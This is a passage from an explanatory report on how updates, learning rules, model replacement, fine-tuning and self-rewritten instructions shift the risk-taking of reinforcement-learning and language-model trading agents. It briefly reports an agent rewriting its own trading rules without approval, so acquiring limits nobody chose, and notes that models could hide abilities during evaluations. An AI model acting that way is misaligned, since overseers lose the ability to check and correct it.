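In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured how much the results of a single update can vary. They made many copies of one agent, updated each on a different random batch, and recorded each copy's score. On Walker2D, a simulated walking task, the standard deviation of these scores was 799 for PPO and 196 for a method that penalises heavy tails in the predicted returns. On another task, HalfCheetah, the penalty method had the larger spread, at 413 against 265 for PPO.

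### What churn could mean for a trading agent

These results come from games and simulated robots, so applying them to trading is an inference. No published study appears to measure how much a trading agent's choices change from one update to the next. The nearest evidence compares separate training runs, which can earn similar returns and still behave differently. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note the same about reinforcement learning in general in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *EvolveTrade* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites its trading policy at fixed intervals, and a researcher could compare the successive policies in this way. A firm could do the same with its own agent by using the design of Jabs and colleagues and recording each version's exposure in a falling market instead of its score.

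Suppose an agent chooses each day between going long, with all its money in shares, and going flat, with all of it in cash. In some market situation, its network estimates total future profit at 5.01 for going long and 5.00 for going flat. A training update on data from unrelated days then lowers the estimate for going long to 4.99. The agent now goes flat whenever that situation arises, so its exposure drops from 1 to 0. The opposite switch would raise its exposure from 0 to 1. In both cases the expected profit hardly changes.

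In a game where only the score matters, two moves with the same expected score are interchangeable. Under a reward based only on profit, long and flat positions are also interchangeable when their expected profits are equal, although only the long position loses money when the market falls. If a trading agent's churn late in training occurred mostly where actions are equally good, as it did in Catch, it would occur mostly where the reward doesn't determine how much risk to take.

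A risk penalty changes the expected return at which long and flat positions tie. If the score is expected return minus 0.5 times variance, and volatility is 20 per cent, they tie at an expected return of 2 per cent. The long position still carries all the risk at that point.

Churn could be higher in trading than in games, because daily price moves are large compared with any edge the agent has found, which makes the updates noisy and the gaps between action values small. Trading costs reduce churn. An agent that already holds shares pays a fee to sell them, so it will sell only when holding none is better by more than the fee, and many small changes in its value estimates will not change its choice. Churn also depends on the type of agent. TD3 and SAC set actions on a continuous scale, so they can adjust a position slightly instead of swapping it for another. Tang and Berseth found less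 churn in them than in DoubleDQN, which they attribute to the separate policy and value networks and perhaps to smoother tasks. The cryptocurrency agents that chose between exposures of zero, a half and one are closer to the Atari case, especially the one trained with DQN.

A firm can also make the switch less abrupt by making the choice probabilistic. In a Boltzmann policy, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With τ at 0.1, the update in the example would lower the probability of going long from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, whereas the strict rule would switch outright. Hussing and colleagues prove that raising the temperature in proportion to the disagreement between two networks' value estimates keeps their policies within a fixed distance of each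 other. But a high temperature also makes the agent choose inferior actions more often.

### Why limits on update size do not limit risk

Some training methods restrict how far one update can move the policy. The best-known restriction is the trust region in TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives as

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]\le\delta$$

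D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The left side is an average over D, the states sampled for the update. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) explains that TRPO's theoretical guarantee of improvement requires a stronger bound, on the largest policy change anywhere in the state space, measured by the same quantity as W. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) had already pointed out that TRPO uses the average where the theory calls for the maximum. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses the average because the maximum is impractical to compute.

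For a trading agent, the substitution removes the protection in rare situations. If x(s) and x′(s) are the average positions that the old and new policies take in state s, then

$$|x'(s)-x(s)|\;\le\;(x_{\max}-x_{\min})\;W(\pi,\pi'\mid s)$$

where the bracket is the range of positions the agent can take. A cap on W in every state would therefore cap the change in exposure in every state, but a cap on the average allows large changes in a few of them. An average policy change of 2 per cent can mean that every choice shifted by 2 per cent. It can also mean that the agent reversed its choice completely in 2 per cent of situations and changed nothing in the rest.

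Suppose those 2 per cent are market crashes, or five days in a 250-day trading year. The old policy was flat on such days and the new one is long. If the market falls 4 per cent each time, the new policy loses about 18 per cent of the portfolio, even though its average exposure over the year is only 0.02 higher. The old policy would have lost nothing on those days.

TRPO's measure is stricter than W on complete reversals. Going from a 99 per cent probability of choosing flat to a 99 per cent probability of choosing long in 2 per cent of states adds about 0.09 to the average divergence, so a limit δ of 0.01 would block it. Going from 70 per cent flat to 70 per cent long in the same states adds less than 0.007 and would pass, although it is also a complete reversal if the firm has set the live agent to take its most probable action. When an agent updates on a calm quarter, D may contain no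 crashes, and the limit then does not directly restrict what the agent does in a crash.

PPO, the method behind several of the trading agents described earlier, limits updates more loosely. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it leaves a band, by default 0.8 to 1.2. If an update overshoots the band, the clipped term does not pull the ratio back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the divergence between the old and new policies. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports experiments in which standard PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, consistently moved the ratio outside the band, while a version with one pass kept it inside. Tang and Berseth warn that even when PPO keeps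 the ratio inside the band for the batch, it "could silently violate the trust region" in other states.

Even a limit that held in every state would restrict only the change from one update to the next, not the total change from the validated version. With a cap of 2 per cent on W, 50 updates in the same direction could reverse a choice completely without any of them exceeding the cap.

### Exploration and frozen snapshots

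Churn is useful during training, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries more things. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN still learned well in many games without its random moves. But performance collapsed in most games when they also removed most of the churn from its behaviour, by having it act on a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames. Tang and colleagues suspect that their churn penalty slowed exploration in one task that needs a lot of it. A firm that suppressed churn entirely might therefore end up with a worse agent. Exploration needs much less churn than DoubleDQN produces, though, since acting on a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

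A firm that retrains on a schedule can also let the policy change with each update on its servers and release only one frozen snapshot. The intermediate changes then never reach the market, so the figure of 9 per cent per update does not predict how often a live agent's behaviour will change. An agent that learns while it trades has this protection only if it trades with a separate copy of the policy that the firm seldom refreshes.

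The firm still has to take the snapshot from a particular update. If a trading agent's churn were 5 per cent late in training, stopping one update later would change its preferred action in one state out of 20, and a test of average profit might not reveal the difference. Shrinking the step size towards zero at the end of training reduces churn. In a preliminary experiment by Schaul and colleagues on an agent with both a policy and a value estimate, churn fell to zero as the step size did. The policy then stops changing, but chance still influences the final policy, much as the seed does. To see what the release will change, the firm has to compare the snapshot with the validated version on stored market situations, including crashes.

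## A learning rule that becomes cautious without being told to

Churn can move an agent's risk-taking in either direction, but some learning rules push it steadily in one, because the agent's actions determine which payoffs it observes. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves this for ε-Greedy, a simple and widely used rule. When a safe action and a risky one have the same average payoff, ε-Greedy ends up taking the safe one almost every time, although nothing in its design refers to risk.

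### The rule and the theorem

ε-Greedy faces the same choice over and over and sees only the payoff of the action it takes. It keeps an average of past payoffs for each action. In each round it takes the action with the highest average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of all the actions at random. The Atari agents that mostly took their top-rated action and occasionally moved at random followed the same pattern.

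Haupt and Narayanan define a rule's attitude to risk by what it does in the long run. A rule is risk-neutral if it chooses any two actions with the same expected payoff equally often. It is risk-averse if it chooses the less risky of two such actions more often. One action is less risky than another if no one who dislikes risk would prefer the other (second-order stochastic dominance). A rule is perfectly risk-averse if its probability of choosing an action tends to one whenever that action, compared with each of the others, pays more on average or pays the same with less risk.

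Their Theorem 1 lets the exploration rate ε change from round to round and requires

$$\varepsilon_t \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\varepsilon_t=\infty$$

so random choices become ever rarer but never die out. One action must pay a fixed amount, and no other action may pay more on average. The payoffs of the other actions must be continuous and symmetric around their averages. Under these conditions ε-Greedy is perfectly risk-averse. The result also holds for a risky action that pays +1 or −1 with equal chance. The conditions on ε are not exotic, because a rule of this kind needs them to find the best-paying action eventually.

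Suppose the safe action always pays 0, the risky one pays +1 or −1, and ε stays at 0.1. If the first risky draw is −1, the risky action's average is −1 and the safe action looks better. The rule now takes the risky action only when it picks at random and selects that action, which happens in 5 per cent of rounds, so the next draw that could correct the underestimate comes after 20 rounds on average. If the first draw is +1, the risky action looks better than it is, but the rule takes it in 95 per cent of rounds, so the next draw usually comes at once and overestimates are corrected much faster than underestimates.

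### Why the total stays below zero

The proof tracks X, the running total of payoffs from the risky action. The safe action pays 0, so the risky action has the higher average payoff when X is positive and the lower one when X is negative. Each draw is as likely to raise X as to lower it, but X changes in almost every round when it is positive and only rarely when it is negative.

As the rounds go on, the last time X crossed zero tends to be further in the past. For X to be above zero now, it must have stayed there since that crossing, through nearly one draw per round. A fair random walk stays above zero for n draws with a probability of about 1/√(πn), which approaches zero as n grows. X is more likely to stay below zero for the same number of rounds because far fewer draws happen there. With ε at 0.1, X goes through about 950 draws in 1,000 rounds if it stays above zero, and about 50 if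 it stays below. The chance of staying on the same side throughout is therefore about 1.8 per cent above zero and 8 per cent below.

The theorem needs ε to shrink to zero, but an approximation gives the long-run behaviour when ε is fixed. Let p = ε/2 be the chance that the rule takes the risky action while it is out of favour. The typical distance of X from zero is proportional to √(1−p) on the upper side and √p on the lower side. The game is fair, so the two sides must balance when each distance is multiplied by the chance of being there. Solving for those chances gives

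$$P(\text{risky action}) \approx \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When ε is 0.1, the rule takes the risky action in about 22 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for a risk-neutral rule. When ε is 0.01, it does so in 7 per cent of rounds. The share approaches zero as ε does, consistent with the theorem.

### Reweighting and optimism

Reweighted ε-Greedy divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the rule chose that action at the time. When the rule has a 5% chance of choosing the risky action, a payoff from that action counts about 4.5 times, since 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.5. While the risky action's total is below zero, it still changes rarely, but in larger steps, and the two effects cancel. Haupt and Narayanan prove that this version is risk-neutral for two actions with an average payoff of zero, one of them safe, provided that ε falls more slowly than 1/√t. In their simulations,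 it failed when ε fell faster than that or when they added a third action.

The square root is a surprising choice, because dividing by the probability itself removes the bias from the estimate. When Haupt and Narayanan simulated that unbiased version, it became risk-seeking. Rare payoffs count so heavily in it that the total moves faster below zero than above, so it spends most of its time above zero. The same approximation gives the following figures for the three versions with ε fixed at 0.1.

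| How the rule weights payoffs | Weight when out of favour | Weight when in favour | Rounds in the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1 | 22% |
| Divided by the square root of the probability | 4.5 | 1.03 | 50% |
| Divided by the probability | 20 | 1.05 | 78% |

Optimistic ε-Greedy leaves the payoffs alone and adds a bonus to each action's average:

$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a(t)}}$$

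Here N is the number of times the rule has taken action a by round t, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after ten rounds the rule has taken the safe action nine times and the risky one once, for a payoff of −1. With ρ at 2, the risky action scores 2.03 and the safe one 1.01, so the rule takes the risky action next. Haupt and Narayanan show that this version is risk-neutral for any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough. With ρ at 0.02, the rule still favored the safe action in their simulations.

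Optimism evens out the choices without making the averages accurate. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, the classic optimistic rule. The average for any action other than the single best one has a bias that, measured in standard errors, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T) over T rounds. Going from a million rounds to a trillion would cut it by less than a third. More exploration reduces the bias but also reduces reward. An engineer who achieves neutral choices may therefore still have inaccurate estimates, and vice versa.

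### Outside the theorem's conditions

Haupt and Narayanan also simulated plain ε-Greedy in cases that the theorem doesn't cover, with 100 runs of each. The preference for the safe action persisted when the risky payoffs were lopsided. When even the safest action's payoff varied a little, the rule still favoured that action but no longer chose it almost exclusively.

The case of most practical concern is a risky action that pays more on average. In one simulation, the safe action paid 0 and the risky one paid anything from −1 to 1.2, averaging 0.1. The rule must eventually find the better action, but it first avoided the risky one for a long time. These simulations set ε to 1/t, so the rule would try an action only about seven times in the first million rounds if it ranked that action lower throughout.

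### How an accuracy fix can raise risk

A hypothetical trading desk uses plain ε-Greedy, with ε at 0.1, to decide each day whether to hedge a position. The hedged position earns nothing, and the unhedged one gains or loses 1 per cent with equal probability. In the long run, the desk is unhedged on about 22 per cent of days, and its daily result has a standard deviation of 0.47 per cent. An engineer then notices that the payoff estimates are biased and installs the unbiased version. The desk is now unhedged on 78 per cent of days, and the standard deviation rises to 0.88 per cent. Expected profit is zero before and after, so a test of average profit would show no difference.

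Unlike a scheduled retraining job, this change leaves a record in the code, but only as a statistical correction. A reviewer could confirm that the correction works without learning that it nearly doubles the risk. Nobody had chosen the old level of risk either, so there is no stated preference to compare the new one with. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 to make the agent adapt faster would have a similar effect, increasing the share of unhedged days from 7 to 22 per cent.

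Restarting the learning rule can change how much risk the agent takes, even if nobody edits the rule. If ε shrinks over time, a rule that has run for years hardly ever takes the risky action. Retraining from scratch erases its averages and resets ε to its starting value, so the new agent tries both actions about equally at first and becomes cautious again only gradually.

### Managers, bees and simulated traders

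Researchers described the mechanism in people before they proved it for ε-Greedy. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that individuals and organisations can look risk-averse simply because they repeat what has worked. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which, after sitting on a hot stove, would never sit even on a cold one. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* later extended the theory to learners that keep sampling a disliked option, but less often, as ε-Greedy does.

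In an experiment by the ecologist Leslie Real, bumblebees chose between blue flowers, which always held 2 microlitres of nectar, and yellow flowers, a third of which held 6 while the rest held none. The average was the same for both colours, but the bees made about 85 per cent of their visits to blue flowers. Biologists usually explained this by assuming a built-in attitude to risk, in which each extra drop is worth less to a bee than the one before. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, reproduced the preference in simulated bees without that assumption. It appeared even in simulated bees that had evolved among flowers with no variation in reward.

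The simulated bees had evolved a high learning rate of about 0.8, meaning that each visit moves the expected reward 80 per cent of the way to the latest result. A bee that expects 0.5 microlitres from a variable flower and finds it empty then expects only 0.1, so it turns to the constant flower, where it still expects 0.5. While it stays there, it learns nothing more about the variable kind. Niv and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, that it visits the variable flower less than half the time at any learning rate above zero. The higher the rate, the less often it visits, so a person who adjusts the learning rate also changes how much risk the bee takes.

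Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found the same asymmetry in simulated traders. The traders use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every situation and updates only the entry for the action just taken. In the basic version, two traders know an asset's true value and decide how much to buy or sell, while uninformed "noise" traders place random orders. If the noise traders buy at the same time as a trader who is buying heavily, the price jumps and the trader loses. The algorithm then gives the large trade a low estimated value and seldom tries it again. A lucky profit also distorts the estimate, but the algorithm repeats the trade, which corrects the error. In very noisy markets, the traders settled on smaller trades than competition would produce in nearly all of 1,000 simulated sessions,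 and Dou and colleagues describe the algorithms as behaving as if they were risk-averse.

The strength of this caution depended on the forgetting rate, the weight that each update gives to the newest result. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a perfect cartel would earn. Higher profits indicate more caution here, because the two traders earn more when both trade smaller amounts. In the noisy market, profits were about 0.8 when both traders had a forgetting rate of 0.1 and about 0.2 when both had 0.001. The lower rate gives more accurate estimates but takes longer to train. A trader facing a rival with a high forgetting rate also earned more by lowering its own. A firm could therefore lower the rate purely for profit and get an agent that trades larger amounts.

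Dou and colleagues warn that if regulators limit an algorithm's complexity or memory to prevent collusion, the limits could backfire by worsening the algorithm's bias against large trades.

### Learning rules that lean towards risk

There are fewer examples in the other direction. The unbiased version of ε-Greedy is the clearest, because it differs from the cautious one only in how it weights past payoffs. Algorithms that plan ahead may be another. In a presentation for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) reported that simulated speculators with planning algorithms learned to trade aggressively in tandem, creating bubbles, and then to unwind their positions together in a crash-like reversal. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes such a market, where the speculators trade alongside investors who buy when prices rise. This is not the reverse of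 the theorem, because the risk comes from coordination between traders rather than from how each one samples its payoffs. Still, replacing a reactive algorithm with a planning one could turn a cautious trader into a destabilising one.

### How far the theorem reaches

ε-Greedy in its basic form makes one choice repeatedly, with payoffs that never change their pattern. A trading agent's choices alter its holdings, and its market may change long before any long-run result applies. The bias also depends on seeing only the payoffs of chosen actions. A market maker is in that position, since it learns whether a quote would have attracted a trade only by posting it. A model that forecasts prices is not, because it can learn from days on which the firm didn't trade.

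The theorem also offers little protection against an agent that takes too much risk, because it assumes that the actions have equal average payoffs. If the risky action's average payoff is even slightly higher, ε-Greedy eventually takes it almost every time, however large the possible losses. An agent rewarded only for profit would be in that situation in a rising market, and any early caution would wear off as it learned.

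## Language-model traders whose model or written rules are updated

The agents described so far store their policies as numbers, such as network parameters or running averages. A language model, a program that reads and produces text, can trade under a policy partly written in English. Its risk-taking can change when someone replaces or retrains the model, or when the system rewrites its own instructions.

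### How a language model places a trade

The trading system in *EvolveTrade*, published in September 2026, has the typical parts of a language-model trader. Each trading day the model receives a prompt containing standing instructions, the date and the current portfolio. It can call tools that fetch past prices, search the news and run Python code. It then outputs a target weight for cash and for each of 15 large American stocks, with a one-line reason for each. Ordinary software makes the trades needed to reach those weights, here simulated at closing prices. Many systems add a memory, a store of notes on earlier trades that the software copies into the prompt.

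The position an agent takes in a given market situation depends on its model, instructions, memory and tools, and a change to any of them can cause policy drift. The provider can replace the model, someone can fine-tune it, or the agent can rewrite its own notes and rules. *EvolveTrade* uses "policy" more narrowly, to mean only the instructions.

### When the provider replaces the model

A firm that rents a language model over the internet usually requests it by name, and the provider can change the model behind that name. The firm's own code, prompt and memory stay the same, so its change control registers no change. EU supervisors still hold the firm responsible for algorithms that others supply. Some providers let customers request a fixed version, but only until they withdraw it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested 30 language models and noted that a hosting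 service had withdrawn two of them about seven months later.

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a later version of that study, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that even models from the same family can differ strongly in their appetite for risk. They warn that a "silent update" could make a strategy suboptimal if a firm had tuned it to the old model. They compared different models but did not observe such an update in use.

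*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) gives an idea of how much replacing a model could matter. Five models each faced the same 52 weekly decisions on how to divide money among the S&P 500 index, Bitcoin and Ether. Intended exposure is the sum of the absolute weights a model chose, before a separate risk layer reduced them.

| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Intended exposure late in the year |
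|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5% | 22.8% | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9% | 25.5% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2% | 31.7% | 0.90 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6% | 38.3% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8% | 34.4% | 0.61 |

Replacing Kimi K2.5 with GLM-5 would have deepened the drawdown by more than 15 percentage points. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In another comparison, Xue reports a loss of 19.9 per cent, instead of 30.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same kind of feedback. Xue reached the models through Poe, an intermediary service, and treats the results as describing the whole channel. An intermediary is one more party that can change a firm's agent.

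### Fine-tuning for ethics and the appetite for risk

Ouyang and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known evidence that fine-tuning for one purpose can change risk-taking as a side effect. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on short dialogues that reward harmless answers (such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb), helpful answers or honest answers. Only the harmlessness dialogues had anything to do with risk. They trained one model on each set of about 60 dialogues and a fourth on all 180, holding back a quarter of the dialogues for testing.

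The researchers then offered each model ten dollars, any part of which it could stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake. Over 100 repetitions, the original model staked 6.98 dollars on average. The model trained for harmlessness staked exactly 5 every time, and the one trained on all three qualities staked 1.82. The researchers also asked the models to divide money between an S&P 500 fund and ten-year Treasury notes. Given typical returns from outside recessions, the original model put 53.7 per cent in the fund, and the one trained on all three qualities put in 34.9 per cent. Given returns from recessions, the shares were 43.3 and 4.2 per cent, a drop about twice as large, which a test in normal conditions alone would have missed.

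The caution was hard to undo. When the researchers told every model to be risk-loving, the one trained on all three qualities still invested the least.

The design has weaknesses. Each data set produced only one fine-tuned model, so the 100 answers from each model still represent a single training run. The bet is fair, so a risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer one stake over another. The paper's introduction describes the original model's answers as mostly risk-neutral, but its results section describes them as mostly risk-loving. The most heavily trained model may also have become less informative as well as more cautious. When it rated companies' investment plans from transcripts of earnings calls, its average score was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the original, on a scale where zero means no change or no information. However, it did no worse than the original on a general reasoning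 test.

The 2025 version addresses some of these objections. It covers 50 models and fine-tunes five, including GPT-4o. The new bet has a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times the stake. It gains about 15 cents per dollar staked on average, so a risk-neutral investor would stake everything. The researchers estimate that a 10 per cent rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

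Fine-tuning can also target risk directly. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to match the risk preferences of specified personas. This improved how the models handled losses. A firm that does this has made a choice about risk, unlike one that fine-tunes for politeness or compliance. The second firm would record the change as an ethical improvement, much as the correction to ε-Greedy would be recorded as a gain in accuracy.

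### Asking the model about its own risk-taking

A language model can answer questions about itself, so asking about its attitude to risk may be a quick check after an update. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices and found that the models could describe this tendency without being trained to do so. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They trained it to prefer, for example, a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They classified every answer as showing awareness of the trained behaviour, compared with 56 to 72 per cent of answers from models trained to steer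 a conversation towards a secret word.

Ordinary models' self-descriptions also gave some indication of how much risk they took. Of the 30 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested in 2024, those that usually called themselves risk-loving staked about $1.55 more out of $10 than the others.

A firm could ask such questions many times before and after each update and investigate if the answers shift. Unchanged answers would be weak evidence that the risk had stayed the same. The models in the experiments were trained to take risks in general, whereas a trading agent's behaviour may change only in a crash. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), self-awareness weakens when a behaviour appears only after a trigger, and a crash could be such a trigger. The firm also can't predict what position the agent will take from a rating of 70 out of 100. Bozoukov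 and colleagues add that self-awareness could help a model hide its abilities during an evaluation, so the method is least dependable where a model has a reason to mislead.

### Instructions that the agent rewrites

*EvolveTrade* leaves the model's parameters alone and changes only its instructions. The process has four steps:

1. After each trading day, the system stores the target weights, the reason for each, the return on each asset and the resulting portfolio.
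2. After five trading days, it gives these records and the current instructions to a second copy of the language model.
3. That copy identifies what helped or hurt performance and rewrites the instructions. Its prompt states: "There is no predefined objective or category to optimize."
4. The agent trades under the new text for the next five days.

The schedule alone determines when the text is revised. The paper does not describe any test that a new version must pass or any person who must approve it. A block of text that revisions cannot change lists the permitted assets and requires the portfolio weights to add up to one, but it sets no limit on risk.

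The paper compares this system with four others. The table below covers January 2025, with GPT-5-mini as the model. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three runs.

| Agent | Tools | What it rewrites | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static base | No | Nothing | 1.89 ± 0.15% | 2.82% | 1.55 ± 0.14 |
| EvolveBase | No | All instructions | 1.82 ± 0.64% | 3.17% | 1.41 ± 0.40 |
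| Static tool-calling | Yes | Nothing | 3.30 ± 0.17% | 2.79% | 2.87 ± 0.19 |
| EvolveStrategy | Yes | Trading strategy only | 4.70 ± 1.84% | 3.18% | 3.86 ± 1.51 |
| EvolveTrade | Yes | All instructions | 5.10 ± 0.72% | 2.39% | 5.12 ± 0.51 |

Among agents with tools, EvolveStrategy's Sharpe ratio is about a third higher than the static agent's, and its spread is about eight times as wide. Without tools, self-revision brought no gain and nearly tripled the spread. The larger difference between the static agent's 1.55 ± 0.14 and EvolveStrategy's 3.86 ± 1.51 can't be attributed to self-revision alone, because only the second agent has tools.

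EvolveTrade's Sharpe ratio varied more across runs than the static tool-calling agent's in all six months tested, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.3, though three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The paper reports no systematic increase in variability relative to the other self-revising agents.

The ± figures leave out much of the uncertainty because every run traded the same prices. With 19 daily returns, market luck alone gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 3.6. Comparing agents on the same days removes only part of this error.

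EvolveTrade did worse than static agents in both of its April tests, and the paper points to its larger cash holdings. In April 2025 it held an average of 27.1 per cent in cash, while the static tool-calling agent held 17.1 per cent. Both had the same tools and starting instructions, so rewriting the instructions probably made EvolveTrade more cautious. In April 2026, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, EvolveTrade held 40.1 per cent in cash and returned 3.7 per cent, while a static agent without tools held 4.3 per cent and returned 11.6 per cent. Access to tools seems to explain most of the caution in that month, because the static agent with tools had a daily volatility of 0.55 per cent, close to EvolveTrade's 0.59, while both agents without tools were near 0.97.

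The rewritten instructions show how an agent can acquire risk limits that nobody chose. The original instructions called for a few statistics and set no position sizes. By the end of the best January run, they filled three pages, capped each stock at 15 per cent of the portfolio and normally kept cash between 3 and 15 per cent. In September, a separately evolved agent put 19.5 per cent into JPMorgan, which the January instructions would have forbidden.

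One of the January rules, like a cap on update size, limits each change but not the total. It requires the agent to raise cash if the portfolio's expected volatility would exceed the previous day's by more than 10 per cent. Expected volatility could therefore roughly double in seven or eight days without triggering the rule, though the other caps might prevent this.

### Rules that must pass a replay

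*MOIRA* (Giannouris, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a test before new rules take effect. Its agent trades pairs of stocks to profit from changes in their relative price. Each day it chooses which stock to buy and which to short (selling borrowed shares), or stays out.

The agent's short-term memory holds notes on the last three days, including what each possible action would have earned. Its long-term memory holds general principles that mention no particular stock. During training, the language model proposes new principles, and the system replays the training period with them and keeps them only if total return rises. The principles stay fixed during the test, while the daily notes continue to change.

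A separate procedure determines when to drop a pair. A score with six components tracks whether the statistical relationship between the two stocks is deteriorating, and news can worsen the resulting verdict but not improve it. If the verdict reaches "Break" at any time in a 23-day cycle, the language model picks a new pair when the cycle ends. The model cannot replace a pair just because it rates another more highly.

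The replay stops the agent from adopting principles that would have lowered its return in training, but like a reward based only on profit, it doesn't measure risk. The main training period lasted only 27 days, so few bad markets could have influenced the result.

In the main 75-day test, updating the principles reduced risk. With GPT-5.4-mini, the maximum drawdown was 8.4 per cent with the updates and 19.2 per cent without them, while the return was 24.3 per cent with them and 2.7 per cent without. Replacing pairs cut the drawdown with GPT-4.1-mini from 21.8 to 4.8 per cent, but slightly raised it with GPT-5.4-mini, from 7.3 to 8.4 per cent. Giannouris and colleagues ran each setting three times and report the run with the median return, so their tables don't show how much the results varied between runs.

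A longer test, over 304 trading days, paired the newer model with a different exposure setting, so the change of model alone may not explain the larger drawdown. GPT-4.1-mini returned 16.2 per cent with a drawdown of 11.1 per cent, using the "Beta" setting, which sizes the two positions with a hedge ratio estimated over the past 20 days. GPT-5.4-mini returned 25.4 per cent with a drawdown of 17.4 per cent, using "No-Beta", which makes the two positions equal in size.

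In the main test, the effects of the setting and the model can be separated, and both look large. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the drawdown was 9.2 per cent under Beta and 4.1 per cent under No-Beta, while the return was almost the same, at 12.4 and 12.9 per cent. Under No-Beta, drawdowns were 8.4 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 3.5 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model also writes its own principles and picks its own pairs, so replacing the model changes the written rules too.

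### Learned caution or a learned limit

Xue's agents also received notes about their risk-taking. A risk layer outside the model cut or blocked positions that broke its rules, and the agent's next prompt reported how often this had happened. In one part of the study, the layer intervened in all of an agent's first 13 weekly decisions and in 77 per cent of the last 13. Xue calls this decline a learning effect.

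The evidence for learning is weak. The intervention rate fell from 100 to 77 per cent because three of the last 13 weeks passed without an intervention. If three such weeks were spread at random among the 26, all three would be among the last 13 about 11 per cent of the time. A second agent had identical rates, but it traded during the same weeks, so a change in the market could have affected both.

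A control condition makes it look even less likely that the models learned from the risk reports. Xue repeated the year with the five models from the earlier table but withheld the reports. On average, intended exposure fell by 0.44 over the year without reports and by 0.48 with them, so most of the decline happened even without the reports. The models could still see their portfolios, which may have hinted that the layer was cutting their positions. Late in the year, average intended exposure was lower with reports than without them, 0.91 against 1.05, so the reports may have had some effect.

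If the firm relaxed the limit, an agent that had learned where the limit lies would propose larger positions right away, while one that had become cautious would still take moderate positions. Xue's models showed little sign of having learned the limit precisely. Late in the year, the risk layer was still changing their portfolio weights by an average total of 0.47, about half of what they had proposed. A researcher could distinguish caution from a learned limit by raising the limit halfway through a run, keeping the reports accurate, and checking whether intended exposure rises.

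Xue also gave three models false reports of severe risk violations. Late intended exposure was 0.14 lower than with true reports for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.10 lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.035 lower for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 difference is too small to interpret, because two results for that model with true reports differ by 0.038. The other two differences suggest that a fault in a firm's reporting software could change how much risk its agent takes, even if the model and its instructions stay the same.

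### What a person can learn from written rules

Written rules are easier to review than network parameters. A risk manager can compare last week's instructions with this week's, see that the cap on a single stock has risen from 10 to 15 per cent, and refuse the change. *EvolveTrade* rewrites its text only every five trading days, which leaves time for such a review. Updating less often may not reduce returns much either. Averaged over three months, daily rewriting gave a return of 0.16 per cent, compared with 1.78 per cent for rewriting every five days.

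But the review controls risk only if the text determines the trades, and two findings cast doubt on that. Ouyang and colleagues' most heavily trained model stayed cautious even when instructed to be risk-loving. Xue's five models worked under the same protocol, but their requested exposures differed considerably. A person who approves a text has therefore approved its effect with only one model, and would have to review it again when the provider replaces that model.

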